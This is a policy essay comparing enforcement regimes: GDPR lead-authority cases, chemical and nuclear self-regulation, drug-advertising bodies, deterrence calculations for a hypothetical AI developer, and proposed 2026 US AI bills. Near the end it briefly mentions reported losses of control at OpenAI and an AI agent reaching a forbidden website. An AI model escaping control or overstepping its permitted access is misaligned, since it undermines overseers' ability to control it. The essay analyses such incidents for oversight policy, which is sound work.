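The GDPR gives one national regulator, the lead authority, the main responsibility for each company that operates across the EU. This saves companies from facing 27 investigations into the same conduct. The Uber case, summarised in European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, shows how a complaint travels:

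1. People complain to the regulator in their own country. In this case, 171 French drivers complained in France, through a human rights group.
2. That regulator passes the case to the lead authority, which is in the country of the company's European headquarters. For Uber this is the Netherlands.
3. The lead authority investigates under its own national procedures.
4. It sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object.
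5. If it rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, settles the dispute by vote. It normally has one or two months.
6. The lead authority issues the final decision, and the company can appeal in that country's courts.

The regulation sets deadlines for objections and for the Board's vote but none for the investigation, so a case can stay at that stage for years. The regulator that received the complaint can press for progress but can't normally take the case back. The lead authority also has to answer to complainants in countries where it has no voters or budget.

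National rules can also conflict. In one case over cookie banners, the Belgian DPA (data protection authority) proposed to dismiss a complaint from noyb because a Belgian court had thrown out a similar one. The Austrian regulator objected because Austrian courts had rejected that reasoning. Each regulator was bound by its own country's case law, so neither could accept the other's position. The case went to the Board, and the Belgian regulator then had to investigate the complaint.

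Critics put much of the blame on Ireland. In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that 83% of cross-border complaints to the Irish regulator ended in an "amicable resolution". It also found that the Board had overruled 75% of the regulator's decisions in EU cases and demanded tougher action, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*. In Ireland's defence, it has imposed far more in fines than any other country, but the Board's interventions suggest that some of those fines would have been smaller if Ireland had decided alone.

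### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU adopted a procedural regulation in November 2025 to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. It sets common rules on which complaints regulators must accept, gives complainants and companies clearer rights to be heard, and lets regulators close a case early if the company has fixed the problem. CADE Project's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* gives the new time limits as 12 months for simple cases and 15 months for others, with up to 12 more months for complex cases.

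The limits should shorten the worst delays. If the longest one had applied to the Google complaints, the Irish regulator would have had to send the other authorities a draft decision by around early 2021. But the rules cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, so they won't help with the existing backlog. A company can also still appeal for years before it pays, and the deadline could encourage regulators to close difficult cases early.

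The EU AI Act avoids the lead-authority problem for general-purpose models, because the European Commission supervises them itself.

### Italy against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT faster than any other European regulator. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. The company restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

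The fine took much longer. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not been open enough with users, as reported in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

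The court found that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, but it did not clear the company, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI had no European base when the investigation began, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024, before the Garante decided the case, OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users, which made Ireland the lead authority.

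OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to open an office in Dublin, as many of its competitors have. But if moving headquarters during an investigation can undo a regulator's work, other companies under investigation will notice that they could do the same. A better rule would let the regulator that opened a case finish it, or require the new lead authority to take over the case and decide it by a set date.

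Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This is slightly too harsh, because Italy also fined Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. Even so, there has been little enforcement. In September 2024 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into whether Google had assessed the privacy risks of its PaLM 2 model before developing it. Google had already replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini, and 19 months later the regulator's list of fines included none for PaLM 2. In February 2026 the regulator opened another inquiry, into X and its Grok model.

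### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview did not pay these fines, which total almost €96 million.

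Clearview argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. The regulators disagree, since the law covers foreign companies that monitor people in Europe. But they can't make Clearview pay by freezing European bank accounts or blocking European sales, because it has neither. The Dutch regulator has looked into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. Either could give the company's leaders a reason to comply, since they might want to visit Europe.

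Rules are easier to enforce against most frontier developers because these companies want European customers. Enforcement would be difficult against a developer that publishes a model's weights from abroad and sells nothing in the EU.

### Whether companies changed what they do

The best evidence that the GDPR changed conduct comes from comparing European firms with similar firms elsewhere. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) finds that, among customers of a large cloud-computing provider, European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to comparable American firms. These are large cuts, and fines alone can't explain them, since few of these firms would ever have received one. Storing less data leaves less to steal or misuse, though it doesn't ensure that firms use the rest lawfully.

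The effect on online tracking was more mixed. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology vendors, many of which handle visitors' data, fell by 15% for EU users in the week after the law took effect. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, and use remained lower only for advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely. This suggests that companies respond to the prospect of enforcement as well as to the text of the law.

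Individual cases are harder to interpret. Uber has stopped the practices that led to its fine, and Google says it "significantly evolved" its handling of location data from 2019 (Coker, 2026, *Google Hit with €403m GDPR Fine Over Location Data Practices*). If Google is right, the change began before the Irish inquiry opened. The 2018 complaints may have prompted it, but so may bad press or legal trouble in the US. The regulator evidently thought more work was needed, because it gave Google six months to comply.

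The law also imposed costs, which seem to have been harder on smaller firms. Demirer and colleagues estimated that it raised firms' cost of using data by about 20%. Websites that dropped vendors tended to keep the biggest, so vendor concentration rose by 17% and Google and Facebook gained relative to their rivals. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those that disappeared were probably abandoned apps or ones that handled data carelessly. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can know how many of the missing apps would have been good.

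Many companies that accepted the paperwork still don't do what the law requires. Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures* reports a noyb study which found that companies had ignored or inadequately answered 83.5% of the requests it reviewed from people seeking their own data. noyb campaigns on this issue and its requests may not be typical, so the true failure rate could be well below that. This should be one of the easiest duties to enforce, because the person who asked knows whether an answer arrived. Yet one user who complained that YouTube had not answered properly waited five and a half years for an order telling the company to comply.

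## Comparing with industries that regulated themselves

Companies in Safe Harbor declared that they met a standard governments had negotiated. Some industries have gone further by writing their own standards and setting up bodies to apply them. Researchers have measured the results in chemicals and drug advertising. Supporters of self-regulation more often cite American nuclear power, where the results look better but are harder to measure.

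### Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. To win back the public, the main US trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

The programme's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste and releases, for example, but each decided by how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a scheme to save office paper could meet this requirement. Members graded their own progress every year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any for doing so.

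King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution:

1. They collected the reports of toxic releases that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.
2. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
3. They predicted each facility's releases from its size and type of product, and scored it by how far it was above or below the prediction.
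4. They compared improvement at member firms, of which there were 130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996, with improvement at the rest.

Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant in a second model, which relied on the few firms that joined or left. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership made pollution worse.

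The comparison with non-members matters because toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the decade, so that total alone could have made Responsible Care look like a success.

But firms chose whether to join, and those that joined may have found pollution harder to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Part of their method used conditions at a firm's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that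 size would cancel nearly four years of the decline.

The size of that estimate depends heavily on the correction. An earlier version of the paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reports that before any adjustment, air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among other firms. Members had more pollution to cut, so the raw figures make their performance look better than it was. Still, the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that the program increased it.

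The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69.3%. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. One likely reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

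### What outside certification added

The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents either.

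Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But the certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether it met a particular limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals and tidy records could pass.

King takes a more favourable view of the programme's later history. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The studies of certification give little support for this view. It is easier to accept his more general advice that effective programmes have outside pressure behind them, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules.

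### The nuclear operators' institute

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs, according to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Its inspections go much deeper than Responsible Care's self-assessments:

1. Every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends two weeks at each site, watching people work and reviewing data, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes.
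2. The team reports the plant's strengths and weaknesses, and the plant's managers reply in writing with what they will fix.
3. The institute rates the plant and discusses the results at a private meeting that chief executives must attend. Executives of poorly performing plants have to answer for them there, according to Claims Journal (2010).

The meeting pressures the people who control the budget. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal units.

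Insurance adds financial pressure. Camacho reports that insurers use the institute's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Northwood University makes a stronger claim, that premiums depend on a plant's rating and that no insurer will cover a plant with the lowest grade. A reactor can't legally operate without insurance, so a plant with that grade would have to close.

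Owners also have a direct stake in each other's safety. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers. The blogger Devanney considers this the reason the industry started policing itself. The fear of losing public support gives owners another reason to care about each other's safety, because one accident could lead the government to close everyone's plants.

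The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the legal power to shut a reactor, backs up the institute. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that utility executives fill the institute's board, so it is hardly independent. But King and Lenox note that it had twice given the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignores its peers therefore risks a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

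### How strong the nuclear evidence is

In *Hostages of Each Other*, a detailed account of the industry's transformation, Rees judges self-regulation a surprising success. Camacho adds that the country has had no nuclear accident since the institute was founded, and cites 1998 modelling at MIT that linked the institute's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that the institute's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

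This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Every utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Serious accidents are so rare that a long period without one could be partly luck. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. Neither the institute nor the regulator had caught it in time. Unplanned shutdowns are better evidence because they are common enough to count, though utilities also save money by avoiding them.

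The arrangement now faces a test from new reactor companies. Of nine in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined the institute's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, told Camacho that it was too early to commit to a model built around larger plants. Jeff Place, an executive at the institute, acknowledged in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the institute had had little contact with some new vendors, many of them developing very small reactors.

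The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning is risky if the prospect of government action helps keep the culture strong.

### Drug advertising in Britain and Sweden

Drug makers in Britain and Sweden run their own bodies to police advertising, and government regulators leave much of the work to them. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, counted what those bodies found from 2004 to 2012:

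| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Particularly serious cases | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from the body's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
| Average charges per year, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

That is more than one breach a week in each country. Misleading claims were the most common kind. Forty-six companies committed at least one serious breach, and seven of them, all among the world's larger drug makers, committed more than ten each. Bayer kept advertising its erectile dysfunction drug Levitra in Sweden as fast-acting despite three successive rulings.

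At these average rates, a company with €1 billion in annual sales would pay about €51,000 a year in Britain and €140,000 in Sweden. The charges are meant to help fund the system, not to punish companies. The British body relies more on publicity and can also audit or publicly reprimand a company. The Swedish bodies could order a company to issue a correction but had never done so.

A high count of breaches partly reflects how well a system detects them. Swedish companies must send in copies of much of their advertising, and monitoring of that material led to 44% of the serious cases there. The British body was also supposed to monitor advertising, but almost all its cases came from complaints. It received complaints from 45 current or former industry employees, while the Swedish system received none from such people. Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest this may be partly because Britain keeps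 complainants' names confidential. A good system would use both monitoring and complaints.

The fall in Swedish rulings against companies does not by itself show that they behaved better. Rulings fell by 23% over the period, but the number of advertisements submitted fell by 41%, so rulings per submitted advertisement rose by about 30%. Companies may also have moved to kinds of promotion that nobody submitted.

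### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They found that facilities were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep one.

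Companies were also more likely to keep the commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is compatible with the first finding, because a company that signs up to escape a particular penalty has achieved its aim by signing, while one that volunteers under routine inspection still expects to be inspected again. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

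### From promise to law: the EU disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. They promised to make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts and stop disinformation from earning advertising money. A European Commission review in 2020 found that companies applied the code unevenly and reported too little for outsiders to judge its effect. In 2022 a larger group agreed on a stronger version, with 44 commitments and more detailed reporting.

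Twitter, now called X, left the code in May 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought it. The code had no penalty for leaving. But three months later, the Digital Services Act began to require the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's first case under the act was partly about X's handling of manipulated information, but the Commission eventually fined X for other breaches, including misleading account verification and poor access to data for researchers.

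In July 2025 the code became an official code of conduct under the act. Signing is still voluntary, but the yearly independent audits that the act requires must now cover the commitments a large platform has signed. Following the code can help a company show that it has reduced the risks, and refusing to join without a good explanation can count against it.

This made the promises easier to enforce, but it also gave companies a reason to promise less. In January 2025, before the change took effect, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Anyone who gives a voluntary code legal force should therefore compare what companies signed before and after, since the compliance rate may improve because companies have promised less.

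### Testing AI developers against these cases

**Outsiders can measure the result.** King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's failure only because a law made factories report their toxic releases, whether or not they had joined the program. AI developers have no equivalent duty. The public learned of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI through a state investigation, and nobody can compare that figure with figures for other developers. It would be a start if every company counted such incidents in the same way, as nuclear plants do with unplanned shutdowns.

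**Inspectors examine the work itself.** The nuclear teams watch operators, while Responsible Care's certifiers checked management systems. The auditors promised in the 2026 White House accord could end up closer to the certifiers, whereas Anthropic's embedded evaluators are closer to the nuclear teams. Peer inspection would be harder to copy, because a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn valuable secrets.

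**Companies share the consequences of a failure.** AI developers share them only to a small extent, mainly because a disaster might bring stricter rules. No law makes Google or Anthropic help pay for damage that OpenAI's models cause. A compulsory shared fund would give each developer a reason to care about the others' testing, although careful companies would also have to help pay for damage caused by careless ones.

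**A regulator can step in.** The EU comes closest to this, because a company that rejects the Code of Practice still has legal duties that the Commission can enforce. No comparable regulator backs the White House accord.

There are few frontier AI developers, which should make it easier to get them all to join a voluntary code. But some have stayed out, as Meta did with the EU's Code of Practice. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* notes that most firms may comply voluntarily only if the code is forced on the few that would otherwise take advantage. An industry body has trouble doing this alone, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can agree to punish one another.

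AI differs most from nuclear power in whether companies can cooperate without losing customers. Regulation limited competition between the utilities, so plant managers could share safety lessons with little fear of losing customers to another plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and a warning to a rival may reveal what a new model can do. An industry body could still pass serious concerns to a regulator in confidence, as the nuclear institute did, without showing them to every competitor.

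## Working out whether a penalty deters, and choosing what to strengthen

Passing a safety concern to a regulator, as the nuclear institute did, achieves little if the company would rather pay the fine than run the test. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to compare the two in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more from the breach than the expected penalty:

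gain > chance of sanction × penalty

Dividing the gain from breaking the rule by the penalty gives the break-even chance of sanction. If the company thinks its chance of being sanctioned is higher than that, it is better off obeying. If the break-even chance is above 100%, the penalty can't deter even a company that is certain to be sanctioned.

### One skipped test under three laws

Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, has a worldwide turnover of $30 billion and this time gains $50 million by skipping its pathogen test and releasing sooner.

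| Law | Maximum penalty | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 5,000%, so it can't deter |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, 100,000 misled customers | $250 million | 20% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $900 million | 5.6% |

SB 53's fines would still be too small to deter Larkfield if several violations were counted. The highest plausible count in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers was 12, for a maximum of $12 million. Larkfield would need to commit more than 50 violations, and be certain of paying the maximum for each, before the fines exceeded its gain. Under the Unfair Competition Law, penalties for misleading 20,000 customers could reach $50 million, although a judge can set a much lower sum for each.

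The EU maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year. With approximate revenue for 2025, the same $50 million gain gives these results:

| Company | Revenue | Maximum EU fine | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $390 million | 13% |
| Meta | $200 billion | $6 billion | 0.8% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $400 billion | $12 billion | 0.4% |

This makes the law look harsher on the largest companies than it probably is, because an early launch may also be worth more to them. If an early launch were worth the same share of turnover to every company as it is to Larkfield, the break-even chance would be 5.6% for all of them.

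Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. If Larkfield expected a fine of a quarter of the maximum, the break-even chance would rise to 22%. In Europe, 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine. At that rate, a $900 million fine has an expected cost of $11.7 million, although a leading AI developer attracts more attention than the average company in those cases.

### Delay and reputation

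A fine that arrives years later hurts less, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. A company whose breach becomes known may also lose customers. Both fit into the formula:

gain > *p* × (*F* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* + *R*)

Here *p* is the chance of sanction, *F* the fine, *r* the yearly return the company could earn on the money, *t* the number of years until it pays, and *R* the business it loses when the sanction becomes public.

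Suppose Larkfield could earn 10% a year. If the Commission took 28 months, as it did with AliExpress and Google, the $900 million fine would be worth about $720 million at the time of the breach, and the break-even chance would be 6.9%. Another four years of appeals would raise that chance to about 10%. Delay therefore makes a large fine less of a deterrent, but not useless. The effect is probably greater on the managers who made the decision, since some will have collected their bonuses and left by the time the fine is paid.

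Reputation matters most where the fine is small. If Larkfield had a 25% chance of a sanction under SB 53, it would have to expect the sanction to lose it about $199 million in business before skipping the test became unprofitable. A loss that large is possible for a company that sells to cautious banks or hospitals. But there is little evidence that customers punish unsafe AI developers, and a skipped test is less likely to upset them than a hack.

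### What the calculation leaves out

A court order or market ban changes the gain as well as the penalty. If the Commission made Larkfield withdraw the model until the company had finished the test, Larkfield would lose most of the $50 million even without a fine. The cap on Boeing's production worked in much the same way.

The formula also treats a company as one person. Shareholders pay a corporate fine, while the executive who skipped the test may get the credit for launching early. Personal liability gives that executive a reason to run the test. It can backfire if staff become afraid to record problems, which is why people in aviation who report honest mistakes get limited protection.

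Some organizations breach rules without weighing the gain against the penalty. Trial sponsors miss deadlines, and OpenAI called part of its own framework ambiguous. When a company didn't know it was in breach, reminders and clearer wording do more than a larger fine would. A regulator also has to guess at the $50 million, because only Larkfield knows what an early launch is worth.

### The regimes side by side

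The break-even chance is only useful with some idea of the real chance, which depends on who is looking and what they can do. This table puts the five questions to the main regimes:

| Regime | What is owed | How breaches surface | Who can act | Record of action | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight broad promises | Outsiders read companies' own documents | No dedicated enforcer | No penalty of their own | Unknown; average score 53% |
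| White House accord, 2026 | Controls, auditor, board review | Auditor tells the board | Task force without power to fine | First deadline is 31 December | Too early |
| Japan's AI law | Cooperation with government | Government asks questions | Government can advise and publicise | Some businesses didn't cooperate | Unknown |
| South Korea's AI law | Risk management, labelling | Most investigations on hold | Science ministry | Fines deferred for at least a year | Unknown |
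| California's SB 53 | The company's own plan, incident reports | Companies, staff, watchdog groups | Attorney general | No case under this law in 11 months | Unclear |
| New York City's hiring rule | Yearly published bias audit | Complaints, many of them lost | City department | One problem found at 32 companies; state auditors found at least 17 | Unclear; 18 audits at 391 employers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents; risk reduction for the top models | Questions, evaluations, whistleblowers | European Commission | Over 30 companies questioned, no fines | Too early |
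| US drug approval | Proof of safety and effect | Gaps show in the application | FDA | Can refuse without a court | Companies run trials to get approval |
| US trial registry | Results within a year | Public registry | FDA | Eight formal notices, no fines | Unreported share fell from 36% to 30%, by slightly different methods |
| US aviation | Approved design, factory and aircraft | Inspections, confidential reports | FAA | Groundings and a production cap; enforcement actions fell 71% from 2012 to 2019 | Some FAA offices can't measure it |
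| Safe Harbor | Seven privacy principles | Outsiders checked the membership list | FTC | 39 cases in 15 years | False claims of membership rose |
| GDPR | Lawful and secure use of data | Complaints, 72-hour notices | National regulators | €7.1 billion in fines; Ireland has collected 0.5% of its total | European firms stored 26% less data |
| Responsible Care | Targets each company set itself | Companies graded themselves | Trade association | No expulsions for ignoring the codes | Pollution no better than at other firms; fewer accidents |
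| Nuclear operators' institute | Industry standards | Two-week peer inspections | Institute, backed by the regulator | Private ratings; one case led to a shutdown | Probably, but hard to prove |

Most of the AI rules are too new to judge by the last column, and they will stay hard to judge unless someone records what companies do now.

### Six things a legislature could strengthen

**Larger penalties** are quick to write into law, and under SB 53 a higher maximum is the only way a fine could outweigh a $50 million gain. But a regulator may never use them, as with the FDA's fines for missing trial results, and a company facing a very large fine has more reason to hide a breach and to appeal. A long list of known breaches without fines, or a growing gap between the fines imposed and collected, would show that the penalty is not being enforced.

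Hiring more inspectors raises the chance of a sanction. In Becker's formula, doubling that chance has the same effect as doubling the fine, and the larger fine is cheaper for the state. But inspectors can find a half-finished test while there is still time to finish it, which a fine can't do. They add little if they check only the easy cases, as New York City did when it reviewed companies that had already published audits. A second team should occasionally repeat a sample of inspections. If it finds many more breaches than the first, or if journalists keep uncovering the serious ones, hiring more inspectors isn't working.

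An auditor hired by a developer normally answers to the developer. A law could require the auditor to report serious failures to a regulator and publish a summary, which would bring in scarce technical skill without the government having to hire more staff. The auditor would still have a reason to go easy on the developer, because it would want to be hired again. Paid assessments can also miss a lot, as PwC's did at Facebook. Warning signs would be auditors that almost never criticise a client, or developers that change auditor after a bad report. Having the regulator choose the auditor would reduce the conflict of interest.

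**Incident reporting.** Reports take little effort and give regulators facts they could not otherwise get. Whether they work depends on the threshold for reporting, since Europe's data protection authorities get too many reports and California's law did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The best check is to compare official reports with incidents that victims or journalists reveal. If these sources keep revealing incidents that companies did not report, the companies are either hiding them or reading the definition of a reportable incident narrowly.

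**Whistleblower rewards.** Employees often know about a skipped test when nobody outside the company does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. At those rates, SB 53's maximum fine would yield at most $300,000, which is little compensation for an engineer who may lose a career and valuable shares. A $900 million fine would yield at least $90 million, so rewards depend on large penalties. Rewards could also tempt employees to wait for a small breach to grow so that they can collect more. Many tips but few confirmed breaches would suggest bad incentives, as would confirmed breaches that many employees had known about for months.

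Under **approval before release**, a company that skips the test can't launch, as with drugs, but a slow regulator or a poor test can do a lot of harm. An AI regulator with few staff could end up with a long queue, or clear it by approving almost everything. Serious faults in approved models would reveal that it was approving too easily. Developers might also keep their best models for internal use, where a rule on release wouldn't apply. A growing gap between internal and public models would be a sign of that.

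### Graduated sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine mild and severe measures in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator should start with persuasion, become harsher if the company doesn't correct the breach, and ease off once it does. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because a regulator should use it most, and loss of the licence to operate at the top. For Larkfield, the steps might be these:

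1. The regulator asks for the records of the half-finished test and sets a date for finishing it.
2. If Larkfield misses the date, the regulator publishes a warning and appoints an auditor at Larkfield's expense.
3. If the auditor finds that the test is still unfinished, the regulator fines Larkfield more than the $50 million it gained.
4. If Larkfield pays and carries on, the regulator orders the model off the market.
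5. After repeated breaches, the regulator bars Larkfield from releasing frontier models.

Most companies should comply at the first step because they know tougher ones follow. Sincere mistakes then cost little to correct, and the regulator can save its lawyers for companies that refuse to cooperate. The middle steps matter as much as the top one, because companies can guess that a regulator will rarely use a ban if that is its only penalty. The regulator also has to notice repeat breaches, which American inspectors sometimes failed to do at the airline SkyWest.

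The EU AI Act has most of these steps. SB 53's heaviest penalty is a fine, and the fine is too small. The law also leaves out the approval stage of what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules, the government approves them, and breaking them is then an offence. California punishes companies for breaching plans it never approved, which rewards vague plans. Approving safety plans would take much less work than approving every model.

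The pyramid has two problems when applied to frontier AI. If each step takes six months, the model will be obsolete before the regulator reaches the fine, so the deadlines would have to be set in weeks. A letter is also the wrong first response to a breach that could cause a catastrophe the first time it happens, so a regulator needs the power to start at step 4 in urgent cases, as the European Commission can.

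### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed almost every item on this list in 2026. The most detailed text is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July, Obernolte followed it with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill limited to frontier models.

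Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Warner had also proposed a bill under which developers would give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

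All four would count penalties by the day, which makes a large difference to Larkfield:

| Proposal | Penalty per day | Days of breach to match a $50 million gain, if caught for certain | Days with a one-in-four chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation | 50 | 200 |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation | 200 | 800 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least $100,000 | 500 at the minimum rate | 2,000 at the minimum rate |

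The two House texts use the same $1 million penalty as California's SB 53, but theirs could deter a company from skipping a test because it accumulates, provided a court treats the skipped test as a breach that continues until the company runs it. Both texts also allow a judge to order compliance, which SB 53 doesn't.

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would also have covered the Hugging Face hack, because both count loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is injured. The June draft gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act gives it 72 hours from when it has reason to believe the incident happened. Neither defines "loss of control", so a company could still argue that an agent which briefly reached a forbidden website doesn't count.

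Under the June draft, an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department would see a large developer's unredacted records every six months and judge both whether its safety plan was adequate and whether it had followed the plan. The draft is weaker on openness, because only the government would get the full report, which would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Auditors might refuse the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but with this much protection they would risk little by writing a careless report. The FRONTIER Act adds a yearly compliance check, with a published summary and a redacted report, and bans payment that depends on the result. It also requires the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for safety plans, which is a step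 towards the plan approval that California left out.

ArcaMax reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, supports the June draft overall but objects to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules, which it thinks could expose trade secrets. The draft already lets developers impose security and confidentiality rules on auditors, so the objection seems to justify careful drafting more than dropping the audits. The draft offers employees reinstatement and double back pay after retaliation, but no share of the penalty.

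None of these four proposals clearly amounts to approval before release. Warner's bill gives the government 21 days to access and test a model. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by dangerous capability instead of computing power, so it would cover a small but dangerous model. However, a developer may not know that its model qualifies until it has run the tests.

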